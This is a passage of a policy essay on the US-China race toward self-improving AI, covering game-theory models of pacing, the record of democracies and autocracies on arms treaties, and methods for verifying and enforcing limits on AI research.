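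Faster safety research widens the range in which firms can pace. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff in the example would fall from 0.2 to 0.08 and the upper cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2. A hazard of 0.3, which previously allowed either outcome, would then rule out constant racing. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm. Nobody has measured the hazard for real AI systems, so the model cannot show which range today's developers are in.

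### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

In the model so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models in secret and reveal them only on release, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race unnoticed during that lag. By the time its rival notices and starts racing, the cheat has a lead that the rival cannot close, because neither can go faster than full speed.

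In the middle range of hazards, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. The firms keep to it because each will race forever once it discovers that the other has cheated, and this threat loses its force if discovery comes too late. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the following limits for a constant hazard, with *g* at 0.5, *α* at 1, *β* at 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.6:

| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
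|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | They cannot pace at any lag |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.2 | About 5 months |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | About 11 months |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | About 28 months |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.25 | No limit |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a modest difference in danger changes how long cheating can stay hidden without undermining an agreement. A faster research loop would probably shorten these limits, because a cheater would gain more in each month before detection. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators stationed inside a company could reduce the delay in detecting cheating by reporting the company's progress before release.

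An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies two firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each can see clearly what the other is doing, a firm considering a stop knows that its rival will notice and can follow. If monitoring is very unreliable, a firm learns of its rival's stop too late to respond, and there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Good monitoring ensures that both stop eventually, but it also gives each a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

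The outcome in that model also depends on trust, meaning how confident each firm is that its rival is rational. With little trust, the firms always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or never stop. With a great deal of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A government might earn more of this trust if foreigners could follow how it made decisions, but they would also have to believe that it understood the danger.

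These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, each team makes one choice without being able to respond to the others, so it can use information only to judge how much it needs to hurry. When the race continues, each side can also use information to reward restraint and punish cheating. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information would play a different role if the states in their model could make agreements.

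Both effects could occur in the same race. Before an agreement, news that two countries are nearly level could make each less careful. Once they have agreed to limit their pace, each needs to know what the other is doing. A sensible compromise might be to reveal whether a developer is keeping within an agreed limit without revealing how capable its systems are, but none of these models tests that.

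### Regimes, factions and the winner's power

Almost all of these models treat a dictatorship and a democracy as the same kind of player. The exception is a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who assume that democracies give more weight to avoiding disaster, citing research which found that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, races between autocracies are therefore more dangerous than races between democracies. A democracy also takes less care when its rival is an autocracy than when its rival is another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy cutting corners.

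This supports the view that the type of government matters, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Care for soldiers' lives might not extend to a danger that voters cannot see and experts dispute. The result for races between accountable and less accountable governments is also discouraging for supporters of accountable government, since the United States would give up some of its extra caution when racing against China.

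Political stability could matter in Fudenberg and Koh's model by making leaders more patient, since a leader who expects to lose office soon would discount the future more heavily. If the hazard grows as the leading firm moves further above the threshold, patient players find it easier to pace, because they care more about the greater dangers that come later. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change the cutoffs. A government that outlasts its leaders would therefore have an advantage only if the danger grew as the race went on. Most people who worry about recursive self-improvement expect that it would.

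Factions within governments and companies are missing, as they were from the two-player models. Some government agencies want to go faster and others want to slow down, and a company's founders, investors and safety researchers may also want different things. These divisions could break an agreement that both countries' leaders had good reason to keep, but they could also expose a secret programme that a united government would have hidden.

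The models also mostly leave out what the winner does with its victory. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind earns less, but nobody conquers it. Gan assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period and counts only the laboratories' losses. Armstrong and colleagues come closer to covering the winner's conduct, because enmity in their model can lead a team to regard a rival's safe victory as being as bad as a disaster. But their disaster risk includes only accidents, so a team that built a perfectly obedient AI and used it to rule everyone would count as a success.

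This omission makes having fewer competitors look safer. A lone team in Armstrong and colleagues' model has nobody to beat, so it would take full precautions and the risk would be zero, whoever ran it. Hadshar and Davidson worry most about a lone team. Their argument is compatible with the finding that competition makes developers careless, but it implies that a merger which made an accident less likely could still be a mistake if nobody could restrain the merged project afterwards.

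## Do accountable governments keep arms agreements better?

Formal models cannot settle whether accountable governments keep their promises better than others. In statistical studies, democracies cooperate more with one another than with autocracies, and their alliances are more likely to survive a change of leader. The evidence from arms control is less favorable to democracies. The Soviet Union was responsible for the largest known case of secret cheating, but the United States has openly left several agreements that the other side said it wanted to keep.

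### Pairs of countries

The United States and China are a mixed pair, meaning one democracy and one autocracy. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, compared mixed pairs with pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies, using records of dealings between states from 1953 to 1978. She found that mixed pairs cooperated least. She argued that democratic leaders can make more credible promises but find it harder to change course, while autocrats can change course easily, which makes their promises less credible. Two democracies can therefore rely on each other, and two autocracies can each leave a bargain quickly if the other drops it. In a mixed pair, the democracy risks having to stay in a bargain that the autocracy has dropped.

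In *Beneath the Surface*, Davis and Leeds (1999) studied the full range of friendly and hostile dealings between states in the same years. They concluded that the absence of war between democracies is only the most visible effect of domestic institutions on foreign relations.

Trade shows a similar pattern. *Free to Trade* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff 2000) found that pairs of democracies traded more openly between 1960 and 1990 than mixed pairs did, and attributed the difference to the larger role that legislatures play in democracies. In *Why Democracies Cooperate More*, the same researchers reported that two democracies were roughly four times as likely as two autocracies to form a preferential trade arrangement. This second finding is about whether states sign agreements, not whether they keep them.

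The Cold War complicates this evidence because many mixed pairs between 1953 and 1978 had one country in each camp and might have cooperated little whatever their governments were like. *Democracy, Political Similarity, and International Alliances, 1816-1992* (2000) gives some reason to suspect this. It covers every pair of states in those years and finds that similar governments were more likely to ally with each other after 1945. If similar institutions made promises easier to believe, the effect should have been just as clear before the Cold War.

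Even a strong result about trade agreements would be weak evidence about AI agreements, because a country can respond to a trade partner's cheating with a tariff but might be unable to retaliate against a rival's secret AI project.

### When leaders change

Elections could make democracies less reliable by regularly replacing the leaders who made the promises. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) tested this in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*. They collected data on when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had, and looked at whether countries maintained their bilateral military alliances from 1919 to 1989.

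Leeds and colleagues found that a change in the leader's core supporters made autocracies more likely to break an alliance early, but did not have this effect in democracies. They concluded that democratic institutions moderate the effect of such changes on cooperation.

Leeds and Mattes (2022) argue in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* that new leaders in democracies have less incentive to overturn foreign policy because of how they are chosen, and fewer opportunities to do so because of the rules for making policy.

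Democracies change leaders more often, though, so the total risk depends on how many changes an agreement has to survive. Suppose that over 48 years a democracy changes its governing coalition six times, with a 5% chance each time that it breaks the agreement. An autocracy changes only twice, but with a 30% chance each time. The agreement then has a 26% chance of failing in the democracy and a 51% chance in the autocracy. If each democratic change carried a 12% risk instead, the democracy's total risk would be 54%, slightly higher than the autocracy's.

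For AI, the relevant period may be much shorter than 48 years. A five-year pause would have to survive at least one American presidential election, but perhaps no change of leader in China. The democratic advantage that Leeds and colleagues found might therefore matter less for a short pause than for a permanent treaty.

### Autocrats who answer to someone

Some autocrats also have to fear punishment at home. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, set out three conditions for a leader to be punished for backing down: people at home must be able to coordinate against the leader, they must disapprove of backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that punishment is possible. A party elite that can remove its leader may meet all three. Weeks compared how other states responded to military threats and found that threats from democracies were no more believable than those from most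 autocracies. The main exceptions were regimes built around one person.

Mattes and Rodríguez (2014), in *Autocracies and International Cooperation*, extended this reasoning from threats to cooperation. They found that single-party governments, whose leaders are more accountable to other members of the elite, cooperate more readily than personal dictatorships. This is the most encouraging statistical result for an agreement with China, because China has a ruling party with committees, rules and factions.

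The idea that an autocrat's colleagues can hold him to account may describe the China of 2005 better than the China of today. Xi Jinping had the limit on presidential terms removed in 2018 and has filled the party leadership with allies, so his colleagues may find it hard to coordinate against him. Even if they still could, foreign governments see too little of what happens inside the leadership to be reassured.

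Snyder and Borghard (2011) doubt that audience costs matter much, even in democracies. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, they examined historical crises and argued that leaders usually avoid threats they can't back out of. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Foreign autocrats may also fail to notice the domestic pressure that is supposed to convince them.

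Their evidence comes from threats, and voters may feel differently about a signed agreement. But their point about substance raises a serious problem for any AI pause. A president who wanted to leave the pause could say the country was now in danger of losing the race, and voters who believed it would see no reason to punish him.

### Agreements that cost little to keep

Countries comply with most of the treaties they sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that this may mean very little, because states mostly sign agreements that require what they would have done anyway. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger punishments.

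Suppose 100 countries sign a ban on a weapon that 90 of them never wanted. Of the other ten, five give up their plans to build it because of the ban, and five build it secretly. Compliance is 95%, but the ban changed the behaviour of only 5% of its members and failed to stop half of those that wanted the weapon.

The same problem affects comparisons between types of government. If democratic leaders expect to be punished for breaking promises, they will make fewer difficult ones, and their compliance will look excellent. An AI treaty could have a similarly misleading record if it limited training runs to a size that no developer can yet afford, because every country would comply until the limit began to constrain its developers.

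In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from the wishes of the countries that join it. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Fuhrmann and Lupu used each country's other treaty commitments to estimate how willing it was to accept such limits, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Countries that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

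This is good evidence that an arms treaty can do more than record what its members already wanted, though statistical estimates of what governments want are imperfect. It is less useful for judging a treaty between AI leaders, because the NPT let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them and required them only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. The United States and China would be in the position of those five, except that each would have to give something up immediately.

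### Cheating in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme. A new organisation, Biopreparat, posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

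Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but knew little about its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The Soviet Union had kept the programme secret for about 17 years, even though the work needed far more people than an automated AI laboratory would. No opposition party, independent court or free newspaper could investigate the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk.

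American compliance with the same treaty is less impressive than it looks, for the reason Downs and his co-authors give. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the convention required little that the United States had not already decided to do.

Democracies have also hidden work that tested the limits of their commitments. In the late 1990s, American agencies secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could have made germs for weapons. They regarded both as permitted defensive research, but some arms control experts disagreed. The New York Times revealed the projects in September 2001. In 2000, South Korean scientists enriched a tiny amount of uranium without telling international inspectors. Their government disclosed this in 2004 and said it had not authorised the experiments.

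These projects were tiny compared with the Soviet one and became public much sooner, which supports the argument that open societies are worse at keeping secrets. But each stayed hidden for about four years. The South Korean case suggests that a government can break an agreement without its leaders knowing, and a few researchers at a private AI company could do the same.

Large structures are harder to hide. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in a place where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did not allow one. For years the Soviet Union denied breaking the treaty, but it admitted the violation in 1989.

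### Leaving in the open

The ABM Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither superpower could attack first and expect to block the retaliation. President George W. Bush wanted wider defences against countries such as North Korea. He gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. The next day, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

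The United States broke no law by leaving, but future partners have to plan for the possibility that an American president will end an agreement, whether or not the exit is legal.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is a harder case for supporters of accountable government. Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. President Trump left the deal in May 2018 anyway. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, while the deal's limit was 3.67%.

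Iran, the autocratic side, was complying with the nuclear deal when the United States left it. Iran had earlier built enrichment plants in secret, and others could be confident that it was complying only because of the inspections. The deal was a political commitment that the Senate never approved, so one president could drop what another had agreed to. Trump had promised during his campaign to undo it, so audience costs, if he felt any, would have encouraged him to leave.

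The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 failed in both ways. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and American officials later said the tests went back to 2008. Russia denied the accusation. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, and Trump also complained that it did not bind China.

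Three American exits under two presidents are a small sample, and autocracies leave agreements too. North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003, and Russia revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty in 2023. Still, the American exits are hard to reconcile with the finding that democratic alliances survive changes of leader. One explanation is that alliances have more defenders at home. Many soldiers, diplomats and companies depend on NATO for work, while few voters or businesses depend on a limit on missile defences. A pause in AI research might have as few defenders as that limit.

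### US-Russian limits since New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits.

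In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep New START's central limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). American officials wanted a new treaty that would cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks, arguing that the two larger powers should make cuts first.

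Russia then said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. In August, Kommersant's *Россия соблюдает условия ДСНВ даже полгода спустя истечения срока действия ДСНВ* (2026) reported that Russia still held this position, but a source in the foreign ministry said the two governments were not discussing a replacement.

On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration that set no limits on nuclear weapons. Its only new element on the subject was a promise of dialogue, as Lewis (2026) notes in *The 700 Club*. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) adds that the United States and Russia still carry out several Cold War measures to prevent accidents and misunderstandings, while China has barely any such agreements with the United States.

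Lewis proposes that all three countries pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites can count these, so the pledge would need no inspections, and nobody would have to cut anything because all three are already below the limit. The pledge would at first be very shallow, in the terms of Downs and his co-authors. Lewis knows this and wants the pledge mainly to gain time for talks before the three countries commit to building more. Gaining time would also be useful in AI, but a cap that nobody had reached would not slow research.

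So far, neither country has announced that it has exceeded the old limits since the treaty ended. Restraint may be able to outlast a treaty for a while, or large increases may just take time. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations on New START, warned senators that Russia could get ahead if both countries started adding warheads to their missiles. Without inspections, an early increase would be hard to confirm.

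The fate of New START doesn't fit neatly with any theory about accountable government. Russia, an autocracy, suspended the treaty first and then offered to keep to its limits. The United States, a democracy, had courts, a free press and members of Congress who urged it to engage with Russia, but none of them could make the president answer the offer.

### Mixed pairs and AI research

Leeds finds that mixed pairs, of a democracy and an autocracy, cooperate less than other pairs, but they can still make serious arms agreements. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of agreements, supported by both American parties, with helping the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals dramatically after the Cold War. The successful nuclear treaties mostly limited things that each side could count, so neither had to rely on the other's institutions.

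When research moves quickly, secretly breaking an agreement would probably be more dangerous than openly leaving it. Suppose two countries agree to work at half speed, and one secretly works at full speed for four years, about as long as the American and South Korean projects stayed hidden. It does 48 months of full-speed work while its rival does 24, giving it a two-year lead. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years could be decisive. If the same country had announced its withdrawal and kept to the limit during the notice period, both would have sped up on the same day and neither would have gained a lead.

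Leaving an agreement openly can still do great damage. A country that plans to leave can stockpile chips beforehand, and its departure frees everyone else from the limits. Countries may also cheat secretly because they expect another country to leave. If Chinese leaders thought the next American president would probably end a pause, they might start a secret project as insurance, even if they would have preferred the pause to last.

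Accountable government would help most against secret cheating, which is more dangerous than open withdrawal. The evidence for this is mainly a few cases, and even democracies kept secrets for far longer than would be safe under an AI agreement. The American record of open withdrawal since 2001 gives China good reason to doubt a promise that depends on one president. A treaty backed by a law restricting withdrawal would be more convincing than another political commitment like the Iran deal. China would have to offer inspectors access.

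None of these precedents involved a technology that could let one side permanently overpower the others within a few years. The superpowers never agreed to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and they never had to control private companies whose AI systems were speeding up their own research. The record gives some reason to expect an accountable government and an unaccountable one to keep limits on large, visible things such as data centres, but much less reason to expect either to keep a ban on experiments that nobody else can see.

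## Can an agreement on AI research be checked and enforced?

Inspectors could make AI research harder to hide, and some of the methods they would need already exist. But a country that admits inspectors may reveal other secrets, and some useful experiments need so little equipment that outsiders would not notice them. Faster research would also leave less time to find a violation and respond to it.

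### Why arms control is rare

Rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though weapons are expensive and both sides should gain from a limit. Each may fear that the other will cheat, but a country can calm this fear by opening its bases and factories to inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries often refuse because inspectors learn too much. Someone who visits a base to look for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

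Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather use what it has learned to attack or to arm than keep the agreement. Suppose deterring cheating takes a 20% chance of catching a violation each month, and the inspected country can safely give inspectors enough access for a 40% chance. Any level of access that gives a chance between 20% and 40% would work. If the country could safely give only enough access for a 10% chance, no inspections would meet both requirements.

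A country that turned away AI inspectors might be protecting something other than a banned experiment. Iraq, for example, had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended, and it still obstructed inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003.

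Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily count ships that took years to build in the open. They did not agree on any limits for aircraft. Civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain did not want inspectors to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

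The INF Treaty of 1987 shows how inspections can check compliance while limiting what they reveal. The United States first proposed visits to any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet visits on the same terms. The final treaty gave inspectors narrower access. At one factory, they could use a sensor to tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of permitted missiles.

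In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections reveal only whether a country is cheating, some deal is always possible, even if a cheater could quickly gain a decisive weapon. The other side would see the cheating immediately and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. This result is hopeful for AI, but it depends on inspections that come close to that ideal.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder in a country where a free press already reports on military affairs and private firms own the sites that inspectors visit. Much American AI research takes place under these conditions. China's government conceals more, so inspectors would threaten it more. Accountable government should therefore make inspections easier to accept, though two open countries would benefit more than an open country and a closed one. The case for stable government is weaker. According to New Books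 Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman's later book, she argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

### What outsiders can see of AI research

A large AI data centre is hard to hide and takes a long time to build. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that a state can learn the broad outline of a rival's investments in computing and power without the rival's help. But it cannot reliably find out what the computers are doing.

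| Part of AI research | Can outsiders see it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres and their power supply | Mostly | Satellites can photograph buildings, cooling equipment and power lines |
| Production of advanced chips | Mostly | Only a few companies make them |
| Chips after their sale | Partly | Smugglers move some, and users can rent others from abroad |
| Work inside a known data centre | Rarely, without the owner's help | The same chips can serve customers or run experiments |
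| Internal use of a new model | Rarely | A company can use a model for research without releasing it |
| Better algorithms and small experiments | Hardly at all | An idea takes up no space, and a test may need only one server |

The last row shows the most serious gap for an agreement on recursive self-improvement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

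Even a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a larger number of chips is easier to detect. How many more it would need is uncertain, because nobody outside the leading companies knows how much a shortage of computing power slows their research.

Automation would change what inspectors need to look for. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch many of them. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project would need chips but hardly any of these people. Copies of an AI system are also harder to find than human researchers. Inside a declared data centre, however, the copies may be easier to supervise than people, since few would object to software that reads every message an AI system writes.

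### Which methods are ready

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check such rules. Three rely on people and three on equipment, and those that rely on people are closest to ready.

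| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | New data centres and some secret projects | In use already, without the other side's consent |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Projects that insiders know about | Could start soon, but nobody knows how many violations they would expose |
| Visits by inspectors | The equipment at a known site | Could start now, but takes many people and leaves gaps between visits |
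| Security features inside chips | Which programs a chip has run | Partly available, but a great power might defeat them |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether a data centre is doing the work its owner declared | Mostly unbuilt or untested |
| A neutral data centre | Whether private work broke the rules | Proposed |

On-site inspection is the most familiar way to check compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, and seven of them include on-site inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible today. It also quotes an assessment that the most demanding audits, which would use surprise visits and continuous monitoring to look for active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

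An inspector who reads a company's code can remember it, but a program can be designed to check the code without retaining it. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent Nvidia chips, lets one organisation run an agreed program on its private data and show others only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the nonprofit OpenMined and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the participants inspected the program's code together and then ran it on data they kept from one another. Harack thinks regulators could use this approach widely now for commercial models. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because it was not built to withstand an attack by the United States or China.

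For more sensitive work, Harack and colleagues propose a procedure that would protect both sides:

1. The owner of a data centre runs its work as usual. Trusted equipment records a cryptographic commitment for each piece of data, a short code that does not reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone changed them.
2. The owner later sends the data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
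3. Computers there compare the data with the codes, so the owner cannot substitute something harmless.
4. The computers run the other side's tests and report only whether the work followed the rules.

The tests can also stay secret, which makes it harder for a country to prepare work that passes them but violates their purpose. This would be similar to the missile sensor of 1987, which revealed the answer to one question and little else. Harack and colleagues think engineers might be able to build the recording equipment within months, while redesigned chips would take years to replace those already in use. Nobody has yet shown that the full system works on a large scale.

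*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a newer design that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The record could show that an owner had hidden some of its work. Inspectors would need other methods to decide whether the work was allowed.

Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it would miss small experiments. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check the research itself. They include rewards for whistleblowers, international search warrants, AI systems that review a company's code, and full-time auditors, similar to the evaluators Amodei wants to place inside companies. Some of these have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention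 lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member has ever used this right.

Scher's most useful suggestion is that inspectors review the code for every large training run to look for undeclared methods. A secret laboratory might discover a better training method on a few hidden chips but want to use it in a large data centre. Inspection would not stop the discovery, but it would prevent the laboratory from using the method on most of the world's computing power.

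Scher also suggests preventing AI systems from becoming good enough to do research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. That may be too late for the leading companies, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Governments would also have to keep existing models from spreading, and Scher doubts that company security could stop a well-funded state from stealing them.

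Secret data centres remain the hardest problem, because code reviews, power sensors and network taps work only at sites that inspectors know about. Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify limits on research, and warns that governments could misuse the same methods to spy on citizens or suppress legitimate work.

### Why faster research weakens inspections

Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a secret project each month. A project that needs 12 months to gain a decisive advantage has about a 7% chance (0.8¹²) of going undetected for that long. If faster self-improvement cuts the time to three months, the chance rises to about 51% (0.8³), even though the inspectors are just as good as before.

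The inspectors would need a 59% chance of finding the project each month to bring the risk back down to 7%. In the earlier example, a country could safely allow only enough access for a 40% chance, so an agreement that worked when cheating took a year would be impossible when it took three months. In Coe and Vaynman's model too, the faster a country can arm, the more closely others have to watch it.

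Using several methods could raise the chance of detection without giving any one inspector deeper access. If four independent methods each had a 20% chance of detecting a violation in a given month, together they would have a 59% chance. But the methods might fail together. For example, a hidden data centre would defeat every method that needs equipment on the site, leaving only spies, whistleblowers and other searches for undeclared projects.

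Inspectors also have to detect a violation early enough for other countries to respond. If those countries need two months to act, inspectors must find a 12-month project within ten months and a three-month project within one. They would fail about 11% of the time with the 12-month project and 80% with the three-month one. The same difficulty undermines pacing in models where firms can hide their progress. Past governments took much longer than two months to respond. By the American account, 11 years passed between Russia's first tests of a missile and the American withdrawal from the treaty that banned it.

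Governments could agree to respond automatically, but false alarms would then be more dangerous. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest country in 2% of months, the chance of at least one false accusation in five years would be about 70%. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a country may be punished even if it complies.

Speed also increases the penalty needed to deter cheating. If a project has a 7% chance of escaping detection, a penalty worth about 8% of the prize is enough. If the chance is 51%, the penalty must be slightly larger than the prize itself. Trade sanctions might be enough in the first case, but few peaceful penalties would hurt a country as much as a decisive advantage would help it.

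### Enforcement by threat

Some proposals would use force to uphold limits on AI research. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, discusses responding to violations with measures ranging from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that countries deter bids for dominance by threatening sabotage. Their plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, would not require a treaty. Rivals might start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, strike data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that this threat already affects the major AI powers. The plan avoids the inspection trade-off because each country relies on its own spies, so none has to open its laboratories.

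However, the threat is hard to make precise. Deterrence works best when each side knows what would provoke an attack. A nuclear test is fairly easy to recognise, but recursive self-improvement happens gradually. Suppose a rival judged Anthropic's progress by the share of research that Claude leads, which was 26% in August. If the rival attacked at 30%, it might start a war when the AI was still only a useful assistant, but if it waited until 90%, it might be too late. The rival might not know the figure, because a company can keep it secret.

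Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. Bombing a data centre would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere or erase what researchers had learned. Harack and colleagues plan for the possibility that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, which would give an attacker more targets to find. A country that expected an attack would have good reason to hide its research, which would make inspections harder.

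Even a limited attack could lead to a much larger war. The target might mistake a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of an attack on its armed forces, or an ordinary malfunction for sabotage. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* warns that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. Hendrycks and his co-authors want countries to explain in advance how they would escalate and to build data centres away from cities. This would reduce the danger, but governments would still have to agree on what counted as a bid for dominance.

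AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* relies more on an agreement. Its "Plan A" is a recommendation written as a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal under which the two countries regulate frontier AI together. Safety research would continue. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that AI research would become transparent and that many companies and countries could get close to the frontier. A country that broke the agreement would then have a smaller lead over those trying to stop it.

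Plan A's thresholds are unclear too, because the same experiment can make an AI system both safer and more capable. Someone would have to decide which experiments to allow. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would also have to trust each other's declarations, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes. He worries that inspectors would spy for their own governments, as happened in Iraq.

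Friedman also doubts the timetable. Plan A would cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power and move from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in roughly three years. By the plan's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist. Even 99% coverage would leave out many chips. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the missing 1% would be 200,000, which is 25,000 times the eight in Scher's example. A single country that controlled all of those chips could do much more with them than thousands of small owners with a few each.

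### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The next exchange is due in November. A channel could help if, for example, American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's computers and Beijing needed to know whether the attack was deliberate. But an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end.

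On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined plans to exchange ideas on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports his account and a more general statement from China's state news agency that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

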